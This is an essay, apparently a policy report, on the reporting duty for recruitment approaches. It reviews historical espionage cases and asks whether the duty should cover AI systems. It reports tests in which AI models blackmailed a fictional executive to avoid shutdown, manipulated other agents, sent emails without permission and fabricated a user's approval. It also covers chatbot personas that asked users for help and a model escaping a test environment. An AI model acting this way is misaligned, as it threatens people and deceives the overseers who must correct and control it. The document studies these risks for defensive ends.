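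Ames told the committee's chairman that he had intended a single deal. After the KGB paid him, he felt he had crossed a line: "I could never step back". But he also knew he could get more money. On 13 June 1985, without being asked, he handed Chuvakhin documents identifying more than ten top-level CIA and FBI sources. He had carried five to seven pounds of messages out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the agency no longer examined packages at the door.

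Ames's contact reports should have been a check on his meetings with Chuvakhin. He kept having lunch with Chuvakhin but reported only some of the lunches. The FBI asked the CIA for the missing reports, but nobody made Ames produce them before he left for a post in Rome in 1986. Even if a firm demand had produced only lies, investigators could have compared his written account with the FBI's observations of the embassy.

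Supervisors in New York had already noted that he filed contact reports late. In Mexico City in the early 1980s, he began a romance with Rosario Casas, the cultural attaché at the Colombian embassy and a paid CIA source. Agency rules required him to report the relationship. According to the Senate committee, he did not, though some of his colleagues knew about it.

He eventually told the agency about her in November 1983, and five months later he gave notice that they planned to marry. She passed a polygraph test. Because he was marrying a foreign national, counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive job, and the head of the CIA's operations directorate accepted the recommendation. The committee found no record that anyone then acted on it, and Ames kept his access. The reporting rule had still worked, because the right office received his report and gave sound advice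 months before he offered his services to the KGB.

In 1989 a colleague told CIA counterintelligence that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. The CIA gave the lead to a single investigator, who was soon busy with training and other work, and the FBI did not arrest Ames until February 1994. By then he had compromised nearly every Soviet source he knew of, and the Soviet authorities had executed several. The Moscow Times' *Ames Case* quotes the committee as describing a bureaucracy "excessively tolerant of serious personal and professional misconduct".

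The CIA had already had much the same lesson from the case of Edward Lee Howard, a trainee bound for Moscow whom it dismissed in 1983 after he made damaging admissions in a polygraph test. The following year Howard told CIA staff that he had thought about going into the Soviet consulate, but the CIA did not tell the FBI. In August 1985 a KGB defector provided information that identified Howard as a Soviet source, and the next month Howard evaded FBI surveillance and fled. A presidential advisory board partly blamed CIA officers' inability to "think the unthinkable" about one of their own. In June 1986 the CIA's director, William Casey, told the operations directorate to be more alert to possible spies in its ranks. By then Ames had been working for the KGB for more than a year.

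### A guard's confession in Vienna

Clayton Lonetree's case began with a relationship rather than an offer. In 1985, while he was a Marine sergeant guarding the US embassy in Moscow, he became secretly involved with Violetta Seina, a Soviet woman who worked there. She introduced him to a KGB officer she called Uncle Sasha. Lonetree later gave the KGB information about embassy buildings and American intelligence staff.

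If he had reported Seina at the start, the embassy could have ended the contact before he met the KGB officer. But the Marine guards were forbidden to have such relationships and required to report contacts with Soviet citizens, so a truthful report would have meant admitting misconduct. This gives a guard a reason to hide the relationship before any spy has asked him for anything. An embassy could keep the ban and still promise not to punish a guard who reports an acquaintance early, when they may only have talked on the metro.

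Lonetree continued to meet the KGB after he was transferred to Vienna. In December 1986, he approached a CIA officer at an embassy Christmas party and confessed. A court-martial convicted him of espionage in August 1987 and sentenced him to 30 years, later cut to 15. On appeal, he argued that the intelligence officers who first questioned him had assured him of confidentiality and had not warned him of his rights. The military's highest court upheld his conviction.

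The case is discouraging for anyone considering a late confession, although Lonetree served less than a third of his original sentence. It also shows how a true report can lead to false ones. Investigators came to believe Marine guards had let KGB officers wander through the Moscow embassy at night, and they accused a second guard, Arnold Bracy. The evidence turned out to be too weak to support the charges against him, and the Marine Corps dropped them.

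### Telling part of the story

Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in debt, also told the authorities about his recruiter, but left out what he had already done. In February 2017 a supposed headhunter contacted him on LinkedIn and put him in touch with a man who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank. Mallory travelled to Shanghai in March and April, and returned from the second trip with $16,500 in undeclared cash. He no longer held a government post or clearance, so the reporting rule for current staff would not have applied to him.

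That spring he got in touch with former CIA colleagues, and in May he told agency security officers and then the FBI about his Chinese contacts. He said he had come to suspect they were intelligence officers. He also showed investigators a phone the contacts had given him for secret messages, and said he had supplied only two papers based on unclassified information.

When he demonstrated the phone, it displayed messages that contradicted his account and that he seems to have thought were gone. In one, he had told his contact that the contact's aim was to get information and his own was to be paid. Investigators found that he had also sent classified material. A jury convicted him in 2018 of conspiring to pass defence information and of lying to the FBI, among other charges, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison the next year. His lawyers argued that he had been leading the Chinese on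 to help the United States, much as Robert Hoffman had claimed about his supposed Russian contact.

Mallory's report was dishonest, but it still gave the government a Chinese communication device and a detailed view of how the recruiters used LinkedIn. For Mallory, it was disastrous. In February he had nothing to hide and could have reported the headhunter's message in full, but by May a complete account would have incriminated him.

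### Knowing and carrying on

Jinchao Wei was a sailor on the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship based in San Diego. In February 2022 a Chinese intelligence officer posing as a naval enthusiast contacted him on social media. According to prosecutors, Wei soon told a friend in the Navy that the contact was quite obviously trying to recruit him for espionage. The friend suggested deleting the contact. Wei moved the conversation to an encrypted app that he believed was more secure.

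Over about 18 months he sent photographs of the ship and dozens of technical manuals, and received more than $12,000. A jury convicted him of espionage in August 2025, and in January 2026 a judge sentenced him to nearly 17 years in prison.

Most training on recruitment aims to help people recognise it. By the prosecution's account, Wei recognised it within days, so more training on warning signs would have made little difference. He was the kind of target who cares more about the money than the duty to report. His friend, by contrast, had nothing to confess and no payment to lose. The friend's advice was sensible for someone who wanted to stay out of trouble, but it would have left the Navy unaware that a Chinese officer was approaching its sailors. The prosecution's public account gives no sign that the friend reported the conversation.

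Courts normally punish people like Wei for spying, not for failing to report the approach. Bryce Pedicini, a Navy chief on a destroyer based in Japan, came closer to being punished for both. *Inside the trial of a former chief convicted of attempted espionage* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) describes how he shared classified information with a foreign agent who paid him. The Navy's charges included failing to report foreign contacts. A court-martial convicted him of attempted espionage and of offences involving disobedience of orders, and sentenced him to 18 years. An additional penalty for not reporting is unlikely to deter someone who already faces 18 years for espionage.

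Jian Zhao, a U.S. Army sergeant, pleaded guilty on 23 November 2026 to conspiring to gather and transfer defence information to people connected to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Active-Duty U.S. Army Sergeant Pleads Guilty in Conspiracy to Gather and Transfer* (2026). He faces up to ten years in prison, and the court is due to sentence him in March 2027. IANS's *US Army sergeant pleads guilty in China-linked defence information scheme* (2026) reports that the indictment accused him of negotiating prices and looking for buyers. If that accusation is true, he behaved more like a seller than a recruitment target, but a guilty plea to conspiracy does not by itself prove every allegation in an indictment.

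In another recent case, British police arrested a US Army lieutenant colonel on 10 November on suspicion of spying for Russia, and US military authorities later took custody of him (Nieberg, 2026, *Army lieutenant colonel arrested in UK over allegedly spying for Russia*). No court has tried the allegations, so it is too early to use this case as evidence.

### What made a report effective

The time between a warning and an arrest varied enormously.

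| Case | What someone knew | What happened to the information | Time from warning to arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollard | He had carried out Top Secret papers | A coworker reported it | Weeks |
| Walker ring | He was a spy, according to his former wife | The FBI filed it, then reopened it | About six months |
| Ames | He was living beyond his means | One investigator, often on other work | More than four years |
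| Montes | A colleague had a feeling about her | DIA filed it | About five years |
| Wei | A stranger was recruiting him | He told a friend | No known report |

A visible act helps because an investigator can check it. Pollard's coworker could describe a package, a day and a car, while Montes's colleague had only an impression. But visibility was not enough by itself. Whitworth's colleagues saw several clear violations, and Ames's house was in public property records.

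The information also had to reach someone with the authority and the time to act on it. Wei told a friend, Howard told his former employer, and Barbara Walker told an agent who closed the file. Agencies could make this failure less likely by teaching staff that they must report any approach they hear about, and by requiring a second person to review any espionage report before an office closes it.

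An agency can follow up a missing report only if it knows that one is due. The CIA had approved Ames's meetings in advance, so it could have noticed each lunch he did not report. No one at the Navy knew about the first message to Wei, so no one there had reason to expect a report. An agency can therefore chase reports on authorised meetings, approved trips and declared relationships, and a simple automatic reminder would cover most of them. It cannot do the same for an unexpected message on a private account, unless it sent the message itself as a test.

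These cases became famous because they went badly, and later inquiries concentrate on the mistakes, so the cases cannot show how much any one of these conditions adds. The evidence on timing is more consistent. William Sebold went to the American consulate before he had done anything for the Germans, and the FBI used him against an entire network. Lonetree, Mallory and the anonymous "RUS" all contacted the authorities after they had begun to help the other side. RUS stopped writing, Mallory lied, and Lonetree confessed and went to prison for about nine years.

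## What AI systems have done to win people over

Every recruiter in those cases was a person. Whether a reporting duty should also cover AI systems depends on what AI systems have done that a target could report. The evidence differs greatly across three situations. In the first, a person or government uses an AI system to approach someone. In the second, an AI system presses someone for its own ends in a test that researchers have set up. In the third, it does so in real use, without anyone having told it to. The last two involve misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

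### People who use AI to persuade

Recruiters already use AI to make supporting material, such as the generated photographs on the 13 fake consulting websites. AI can also carry on the conversation with the person being recruited. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to exchange messages with the public. The paper describes four experiments, involving 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, that compared AI with skilled human persuaders.

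In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a policy, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. After the debaters had trained against it for about eight hours, it still led them by 4.1 points. It also beat professional charity canvassers by 5.9 points.

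In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A recruiter who wants an AI to pass as a human headhunter would have to accept much the same limits, because long, instant replies would give it away. The AI would then be about as persuasive as a very good human, but it could talk to thousands of targets at once.

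In follow-ups five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters less to a recruiter, who may need to change a target's mind only long enough for them to send a document. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much less serious decision than betraying an employer.

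*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found AI persuasive in conversation. In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

AI can also organise an influence campaign. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test on simulated social networks. Anthropic told a version of the model with reduced safety training to run a several-week campaign either to depress turnout for a candidate or to inflame social divisions. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

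Those scores fall in the range for Anthropic's upper manipulation threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can run a deceptive operation almost without human help, build relationships and exploit people's trust, much as a recruiter does when befriending a target. The company judged the result inconclusive because the model scored near the test's maximum and Claude itself played the targets. The test is good evidence that the model can manage accounts and recover from bans, but weak evidence that real people would come to trust it.

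These studies all measure what AI systems can do, and none involves an intelligence service recruiting a clearance holder through a chatbot. If a service did this, the target would have to report it under SEAD 3 like any other suspected foreign approach.

### Covert argument in everyday conversations

A company or an intruder could also alter a chatbot that people already trust. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a test of whether a subtler alteration would persuade people.

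Researchers built a chatbot service and had people use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks. One group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

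| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question attitude scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Plausible range for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 17 to 25 |

The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. The shift on the three-question scale is probably real, but tiny.

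The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. After five weeks it had mentioned basic income to only a third of its users. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics, but the share reached only 60 percent. If those 60 percent account for the whole effect, their average shift was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which is a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert chatbot was also allowed to raise the subject only in passing, and at most once in a relevant session.

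A slanted chatbot was more persuasive when the researchers chose the topic. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues gave participants an incentive to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Participants' attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

These results are mildly reassuring about the risk that someone could tamper with an office chatbot to change opinions across a whole agency. They are less reassuring about a single official who often asks a chatbot about the decision someone wants to influence. That official might also have nothing to report, because people can't disclose an attempt at persuasion that they didn't notice. An open conversation is far more persuasive, but the target knows it took place.

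### Blackmail in a simulated company

In all of this research, people set the AI's goal. The best-known tests of an AI system pressuring someone for its own ends are in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. *Agentic Misalignment* gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of fictional companies. In the main blackmail scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair.

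Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened Johnson in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent, though nobody had told the models to. The typical threat was that the affair would come out unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic had described a similar test a month earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4. That test produced the 84 percent figure in Improve the News' *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 Found to Blackmail Developers in Tests*.

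Anthropic and OpenAI then tested each other's models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, every model tested tried to blackmail its simulated operator at least some of the time. Anthropic's researchers still concluded that "no model we tested was egregiously misaligned".

The main objection is that the researchers wrote the story to produce this ending. They gave the model a reason to act, a damaging secret and very few other options. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* that the behaviour is essentially impossible to trigger without trying, and that Claude is not the only model to show it. The 96 percent comes from running one script many times, so it does not estimate how often a model would threaten a real employee who was neither having an affair nor planning to shut it down.

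The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. Anthropic checked this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed Johnson in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This makes play-acting a less likely explanation, although a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its behaviour.

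Because Johnson was fictional, the tests also provide no evidence of how a real executive would respond. A real executive would have a strong reason to keep quiet, because reporting the threat would mean revealing the affair. SEAD 3 might not require him to report it, since the threat was meant to stop a shutdown rather than to obtain protected information.

### Threats and manipulation in later reports

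Anthropic has continued to publish such findings, but in several of them the target was another AI. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* covers a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The model had sent emails without permission. In a test with several AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision), it had also manipulated or deceived other participants when pushed to optimise its goals.

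Two months later Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview. The testing firm Andon Labs had put an early version in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026), the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies to dictate prices. Under the model's instructions, quoted in *Andon Labs*, a summary of the firm's work, only the most profitable agents would stay in operation and the others would be shut down. The model could have carried out its threat, but the competitor was software and the instructions encouraged ruthlessness.

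The September 2026 report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers far more situations. In about 4,100 sessions, another AI played users and set up situations meant to provoke bad behaviour, and a third scored the results. The scores for behaviour that the model starts on its own include self-preservation and contacting outsiders without permission, but threats and bribes have no separate score. Anthropic also monitored its staff's use of the model and found no "overtly malicious actions", though it did find rare cases of deception. In one, the model had to show that a user had approved a deletion. To finish the user's task, it supplied a quotation that the user had never written.

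Tests of this size can miss rare behaviour. If a model made no threats in 4,100 independent sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,400, by the usual statistical rule. Ordinary use should provoke threats less often than these sessions do, but it involves vastly more conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that running any feasible number of sessions would not be enough to describe such rare behaviour fully.

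### AI agents that pay people

Payment is the one ordinary inducement AI agents already offer to real people. On the website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports more than 776,000 sign-ups, by the platform's own count. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, workers receive stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value.

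Reports about RentAHuman give good reason to doubt how much work takes place there. The Decoder described the site as probably a joke. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the platform was claiming more than 70,000 registered workers. A $40 job to collect a parcel had attracted 30 applicants but was still not done. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing.

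A smaller project provides firmer evidence. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. AI agents chose the stock, set the prices, and could pay Andon Labs for help with physical tasks such as restocking.

All of this is ordinary paid work. Somebody set up each agent and gave it money to spend, and none of the jobs required a worker to break a promise or reveal a secret. But the arrangement has features that appear on official lists of warning signs, including an unidentified client and payment in cryptocurrency. A foreign intelligence service could post a task through an agent, and the worker would find it very hard to tell who was behind it. This risk is plausible but so far conjectural.

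### Users who fought to keep a model

People can also help an AI system because they are fond of it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had been talking to, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back as an option.

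In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they cannot represent ChatGPT's users in general.

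Users' affection for GPT-4o coincided with one reversal by OpenAI, and their campaign to keep the model continued afterward. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

This support was sincere, and there is little reason to call it recruitment, since a recruiter asks for help and usually wants it kept secret. Lai attributes the protest to users' reliance on the model, their attachment to it and their anger at losing the choice, not to requests from the model. The users also acted in public and needed no inside access.

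Attachment to a model can still affect decisions without anyone asking for anything. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. The warning applies more strongly to an engineer who helps decide whether to retire a model than to a customer who posts about it, because the engineer's attachment would create something like a conflict of interest.

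### Chatbot personas that asked for help

The closest thing to recruitment in real use appears in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), which draws on hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a chatbot. The chatbot would adopt a mystical persona, and the user would then begin a project on its behalf. This pattern took off in April 2025, mostly among users of GPT-4o. Some users posted prompts meant to produce the same persona in other people's chatbots. Others built websites, published manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, users began such projects in about 30 percent of cases.

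In this episode, the chatbot's own messages often suggested actions to the user, including moving the persona to another company's model, so it resembled recruitment more than #keep4o did. A later count put the recorded cases at 115, with a guess that the true number was in the thousands or tens of thousands.

But the evidence is mostly public posts, with few complete conversations. In the few that Lopez found, the user had often started by pasting in a prompt meant to awaken a persona. Lopez tried several of these prompts, and about half worked. A user who pastes in such a prompt has partly asked for what follows. The chatbot also need not have a plan for this pattern to arise, because any text that gets people to repost it will spread. Lopez similarly notes that biological parasites need not intend to exploit their hosts.

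These users also had no secrets to give away, as far as their posts show. If one of them had worked at an AI company and been asked to copy the model's files, that would have been a recruitment approach in the ordinary sense. Lopez reports no such request.

### Which inducements are documented

| Inducement | Evidence from tests | Evidence from real use |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Models blackmailed a fictional executive | No case among those described here |
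| Persuasion | AI outdid debaters and canvassers | A small effect when researchers told a chatbot to argue covertly |
| Attachment | Not what these tests measured | Users campaigned for GPT-4o; some personas asked for help |
| Payment for ordinary work | Not what these tests measured | AI agents have hired people for errands |
| Payment for breaking a duty | No case among those described here | No case among those described here |

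The strongest evidence is on persuasion, which researchers have tested in large randomised experiments with real people. The evidence on threats is much more dramatic but comes from simulations in which no human was at risk. People's attachment to chatbots is well documented, but only the persona cases suggest that a chatbot has used it to get something done.

A complete recruitment by a misaligned AI, from spotting someone with useful access to obtaining their secret help, remains conjecture. Different systems have carried out parts of this process in different settings, usually because someone told them to or built a scenario that pushed them towards it. For now, a person in a sensitive job is therefore more likely to receive an AI-written approach from a human recruiter than one from an AI acting for itself, although the two messages could look identical.

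## How a duty to disclose inducements from AI systems would work

If a message from a human recruiter can look identical to one from an AI system acting for itself, a reporting rule shouldn't depend on the recipient knowing who sent it. Americans with security clearances must already report many approaches from people, but no one seems to have published a proposal to make people in sensitive jobs report offers, threats and appeals from AI systems acting for themselves.

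### The nearest proposals

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It describes how a model working inside an AI company might bribe, blackmail or persuade employees to give it more access or copy it to an outside server. The paper suggests that companies monitor conversations between the model and staff, train staff to resist manipulation, and use anonymous feedback and interviews to notice shifts in opinion. An employee might mention a strange offer in such an interview, but a duty to report would require them to raise it without waiting for the interview.

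Other work on AI and insider threats treats the AI system as the insider, not as a recruiter of insiders. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* recommends that the US government evaluate and monitor models in high-stakes jobs, as it already does with people. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes giving AI systems at AI companies a way to report misconduct and training them to use it. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, find no meaningful exchange between AI and personnel security, which may explain why a duty to report inducements from AI systems has had so little attention.

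Other proposals cover ordinary personnel security at AI companies. The forum post *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* recommends that AI developers, chip makers and regulators screen new staff for traits such as deceitfulness and watch employees for money trouble or sudden wealth. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers confidentially tell regulators how they defend against insiders. It notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet stop a sophisticated insider, such as one working with a foreign intelligence service. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked the US government to create a whistleblower programme covering "dangerous signs of AI control loss" and to list security incidents that companies must always report.

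According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "personnel vetting" as one kind of help they could offer. Officials had also suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. A duty to disclose offers from AI systems would be less divisive, because there would be no reason to treat foreign-born engineers differently from others.

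A few people in the industry already have disclosure duties because they hold security clearances. Those rules can cover an affair with a person.

### What AI laws require now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report "critical safety incidents". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

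A model's attempt to bribe or blackmail an engineer would rarely count as a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, describes the law's four categories in proposed amendments published alongside *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. A third category covers catastrophic harm, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. If a model threatens an engineer and she refuses to help it, nobody is hurt, and a blunt threat may involve no deception.

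California may widen the law. The governor has ordered recommendations for a new definition of critical safety incidents, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI wants developers to report events such as a model getting around its controls, even if no harm follows, as well as near misses. A refused bribe could count as a near miss, but the company would know about it only if the engineer told someone or a monitor caught it.

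SB 53 does more for employees who choose to report, although its protections and reporting channels do not require engineers to report anything. Staff responsible for managing serious risks can sue an employer that retaliates against them, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Companies must also let these employees anonymously report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and must update them monthly on any investigation (Mondaq's 2025 copy of the same article). Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, and these reports are exempt from California's public-records law, according to the bill digest on CalMatters.

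The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for such systems as of July 2025. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. LawAI argues that providers should also have to report a material increase in the risk of harmful manipulation, but says the current text leaves it unclear whether they must.

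In early December 2026, three major bills on frontier AI were before the U.S. Congress, and none had passed. The SAFE AI Act would require companies that build frontier models to have safety frameworks and report incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator and a system of evaluations but set no binding federal safety standards. A narrower bill from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. Developers could file a first report in good faith and add details later, according to the Office of Rep. Moran, its sponsor. The same arrangement would help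 an employee who is deciding whether to mention an odd offer.

Congress has been less consistent about whistleblower protection, although LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* finds support for it even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, included a section on it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, criticizes that bill for omitting the protections while inviting the public to report incidents.

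Whistleblower laws mostly ban retaliation, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines them that way. Turning a right to speak into a duty could weaken that protection, because an employer may argue that someone whose job includes reporting was only doing that job and not blowing the whistle. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) therefore recommends that laws expressly protect "duty speech". It also recommends that they cover outside firms that assess AI risks as well as employees. A duty to disclose offers from AI systems would need both protections.

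### Reading SEAD 3 with an AI system in mind

SEAD 3 does not mention AI, so whether it applies to an approach by an AI system depends on definitions written with people and organisations in mind.

The Security Executive Agent defines a foreign national as "any person" who is not a US citizen or US national. If an AI system counted as a person, it would be a foreign national because it has no citizenship. A clearance holder who told a chatbot about an illness could then have to report exchanging personal information with a foreign national. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended that, so the clause almost certainly covers only the human behind the account, if there is one.

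A "foreign intelligence entity" must be a state, an organisation or a person. If a foreign agency runs a chatbot to collect secrets, contact with it is reportable because of who runs it. An American company's model that sought secrets for its own ends would be neither foreign nor an organisation. The clause may still apply in practice, because it also covers suspected entities. Someone who receives an odd message from an unknown account can reasonably suspect that a foreign service is behind it, whether a person or a program wrote it.

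The clause on attempted elicitation, blackmail and enticement fits better because it applies "regardless of means" and no matter who makes the attempt. If a chatbot tries to blackmail a clearance holder into revealing a secret, the holder should assume that the attempt is reportable.

However, the clause covers only attempts to obtain classified or legally protected information, and a misaligned model might have little use for secrets. It might try to get more computing time, an outside internet connection, a copy of its own weights, or a monitor switched off. The clause would not cover a request that a cleared engineer switch off a monitor for an hour, because the request is for an action rather than information.

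The duty to report colleagues has a similar gap. It applies to the conduct of other "covered individuals", whom the directive defines as persons. An analyst would have to report a colleague who refused to follow security rules on a classified network, but this clause does not require her to report an AI agent that did the same.

Agency heads can add their own requirements, so they could close these gaps without waiting for a new directive. It would be enough to add one sentence requiring people to report any attempt, by a person or an automated system, to get them to disclose protected information, grant access or weaken a security control without authorisation. Most employees of AI companies presumably hold no clearance, though, so they would still need a separate rule.

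### A draft duty: who reports, and what

The draft below is an illustration based on the rules and evidence on human recruiters. No government or company appears to have adopted anything like it.

The duty should bind people whose secret help would be useful to an AI system. At a developer, these are the staff who can copy a model's weights, change its training, widen its access or switch off its monitoring. The duty should also cover data-centre operators, who control the machines, outside evaluators, whose results can delay a release, and officials who decide whether a model may be released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and their goodwill would clearly be useful to a model.

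The duty should also cover executives. SEAD 3 exempts the most senior elected officials, who have no clearance that could be revoked, but a company's board can restrict a chief executive's access to a model. The duty should not cover ordinary users, because they have nothing to give an AI system that would justify the intrusion.

The trigger has to be narrower than contact, because many of these people talk to AI systems all day. A covered person would have to report when an AI system, or an unknown sender who might be one, does any of the following:

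- It offers them a personal benefit in return for doing, or not doing, something in their job.
- It threatens to harm them or someone else, or to reveal something about them, unless they do what it wants.
- It asks them to hide something from the people who oversee the system, or to act where no record will be kept.

Each of these is an event the person can point to in a text. LawAI recommends using observable events like these for companies' incident reports, because a test that depends on judging catastrophic risk leaves a developer unsure whether it must report. Even observable events can be hard to define in law. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still hadn't settled which incidents were reportable. A company can add a short list to its staff rules much sooner and revise it when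 staff misread it.

An offer should count even if the model could not deliver on it, since an engineer cannot easily tell an empty promise from a real one. But anything a model writes in an evaluator's test would be exempt, because evaluators provoke threats on purpose. Deals that the company has approved would also be exempt. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies list the situations in which honest negotiation with AI systems would be valuable, and forbid staff to deceive the systems in those situations. If a company openly offered a model something in return for its cooperation, the employee handling the exchange would have nothing to disclose unless the model then offered her a private reward.

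### Where the report goes and what happens next

Companies use AI systems to sort messages, summarise documents and run their software, so a system that works inside a company may be able to read the security officer's mail, which a spy normally cannot do. If the model can see employees' reports, it can learn who files them and avoid those people, and if it can edit the reports, it can change the evidence.

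The report should therefore go to a named person by telephone, on paper or face to face. The written record should be kept on a system that no AI model can reach, and the employee should not use an AI assistant to help write it. Automating these reports would be a mistake, although SEAD 3's instruction to automate reporting as far as practicable makes sense for large numbers of holiday itineraries. The report should record the model's name and version, the time of the conversation and where it is stored, instead of the foreigner's name and citizenship that SEAD 3 requires.

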